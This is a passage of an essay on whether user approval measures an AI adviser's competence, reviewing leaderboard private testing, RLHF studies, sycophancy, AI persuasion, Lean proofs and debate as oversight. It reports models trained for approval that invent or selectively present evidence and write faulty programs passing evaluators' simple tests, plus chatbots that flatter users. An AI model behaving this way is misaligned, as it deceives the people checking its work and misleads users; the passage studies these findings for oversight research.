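An adviser rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of the votes between them. The rating measures acceptance, and it comes close to measuring authority if ordinary users are a qualified audience, as some acceptance accounts allow.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the ranking was not a fair measure even of acceptance, because some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To show how this can raise a company's score, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

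LMArena, which runs the site, answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the expected statistical noise. That is correct, but private testing is useful because of this noise. If a company enters 27 identical models and each rating is uncertain by about 20 points either way, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. This advantage is small, equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of the votes against an equal opponent, and it disappears as people cast new votes after the release. LMArena estimated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also said any company could test privately. Most of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

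New votes don't correct for a company choosing the version that users like best. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena thinks it's good that the site helps companies find their best models, but the votes identify the best model only if users prefer better answers. Software developer Simon Willison noted that Meta released a different version of Llama 4 from the one that did so well on the leaderboard.

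*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well a model performs in long and consequential tasks. This goes too far where users can check an answer, as when they test whether a program works by running it before they vote. But users who ask whether two medicines are safe together can usually judge only how the answer reads.

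### Training for approval

Developers commonly train chatbots on human judgements. People judge a sample of answers, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers that this program scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this training affected both people's approval of the answers and the answers' correctness.

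In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs and evaluators had ten minutes to test each one. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after the training.

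| Task and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, predicted Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, the answers were correct only slightly more often, and the evaluators in the first row did worse than chance. The trained model invented evidence or selected it misleadingly, and its faulty programs passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

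The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time would have caught more mistakes. But most users don't spend ten minutes checking an answer either. The experiment also shows why researchers should record approval and correctness separately, since approval alone would have suggested that the training had worked.

### Flattering answers

An adviser can win approval by agreeing with people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a flattering version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted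 it more.

Advice about quarrels can't be checked against a list of correct answers. In another part of the study, Cheng and colleagues used cases from an online forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. This compares the models' verdicts with a crowd's, so it doesn't establish that the models were mistaken. But the crowd had no stake in the quarrels, which is a reason to prefer its judgement to the writers'.

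People may choose flattery without thinking that it is better advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. People may therefore choose a chatbot for reasons other than believing it is competent, and an acceptance theorist could reasonably refuse to count such a choice as acceptance.

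*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested one model under different instructions. When a simulated user kept disputing its answers to factual questions, accuracy was 81.9 per cent with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6 per cent with no special instructions, and 8.7 per cent with instructions to flatter heavily. People who talked to the most accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They also trusted it less than the version without special instructions.

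This doesn't show that people punish correct answers, because the participants weren't asking the factual questions. They were discussing matters such as a four-day working week, or getting comments on an email, and may have disliked the accurate version's manner. Extra flattery didn't raise ratings above the ordinary model's, and the finished emails did not differ detectably in quality.

Flattery can mislead even when everything the chatbot says is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they had to be even. Someone who suspects that the rule is "multiples of four" learns nothing from 8, 12 and 16, because they fit both that guess and the real rule. Participants who saw randomly chosen examples found the rule 29.5 per cent of the time, nearly five times as often as those who used an ordinary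 GPT model. A benchmark that marked each example separately would not have detected this problem.

### Out-persuading experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade others professionally or in competition. Participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

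The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The gap remained after debaters had eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written in their place. Limiting the AI to messages of human length and speed closed the gap. Without the limit, it wrote an average of 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

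The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it could make. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study with 76,977 participants, found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

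The AI could also change what people did. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Most of the AI's effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

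These experiments test only acceptance. Nobody can look up whether a political proposal is right, and listeners who heard true and relevant facts may have had good reason to change their minds. But suppose the same system argued for a proposal with one group and against it with another, and persuaded both. If listeners' acceptance gives a speaker authority, the system would be an authority for each group on contradictory claims. Defenders of that view would have to say that the listeners weren't a qualified audience, and listeners who can't tell true claims from false ones probably aren't.

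### Proofs that a program can check

Users may be unqualified to judge a machine, but specialists may also struggle with some questions. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a computer language for writing mathematics. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI said results without such proofs could contain errors.

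A Lean user writes a theorem and its proof in the Lean language, and a small program checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. If any step fails, the program rejects the proof. The proof author's reputation and eloquence make no difference, so the check tests competence at proving the statement as written.

People still have to confirm that the statement means what its author claims. Suppose someone announces a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, a famous unsolved problem, but has accidentally defined "prime" to include every odd number. Lean would accept the proof, because infinitely many pairs of odd numbers do differ by two. Mathematicians could find the mistake by reading the definition, which is usually much quicker than checking a long proof. They would also have to judge whether the result was new or interesting, which Lean doesn't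 check.

A manuscript without a Lean proof has to convince mathematicians who read it. Their acceptance is good evidence when they have gone through the argument, as Wallis went through Hobbes's, but a specialist who needed two weeks for each manuscript would take almost four years to check 100. Wen and colleagues' results are a reason not to rush her, because a model trained for approval may produce errors that are hard to see.

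Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, partly satisfies Hobbes's demand that someone with a science be able to demonstrate its truth to another. A mathematician who follows the proof knows the result in Hobbes's sense, but one who sees only that Lean accepted it is trusting the program. She has good reason to trust it, since the checking program is short enough for specialists to examine and has a long record of use.

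### Research without an answer key

Most research has nothing like Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A different model, tried on one of the questions, did no better.

Using unpublished work avoids one fault of the programming benchmarks, because models can't have seen the answers in training. However, success meant acceptance by a very small audience, the authors themselves. They were well qualified, since few people could have thought harder about the questions, but they may have preferred their own approach. Researchers could check this by mixing the agents' work with that of human teams and hiding who wrote what. Two cases are also too few to show how often agents fail.

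Competence in research can become clear later, if other people repeat an experiment or build on it successfully. Until then, specialists' judgement may be the best evidence available. That evidence would be weakest if an agent's idea were good for reasons the specialists did not yet understand.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for people to judge systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for different answers, each pointing out mistakes in the other's case, and a less informed judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. For example, a patient who couldn't find a flaw in a treatment plan might recognise it once a second model pointed it out.

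When laypeople watch human experts debate, the better debater may not be the better expert. Two copies of the same model are equally skilled at debating, so the result is more likely to depend on which side is right.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read and quote from a story that the judges could not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. When weaker language models were the judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges find the right answer. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, which used the same collection of texts, training for approval had the opposite effect, perhaps because there was no opponent to expose a misleading argument.

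Debate helps less when the debaters have no text to quote. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. But on tasks where judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate had no consistent advantage over judges answering alone.

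These experiments test both acceptance and competence, because the judge decides which side to accept and the researchers compare that decision with a known answer. On a question that nobody has answered, the researchers would have only the judge's decision. If a flaw in a proof takes a specialist weeks to understand, a judge with an hour may not recognise it even after a debater points it out.
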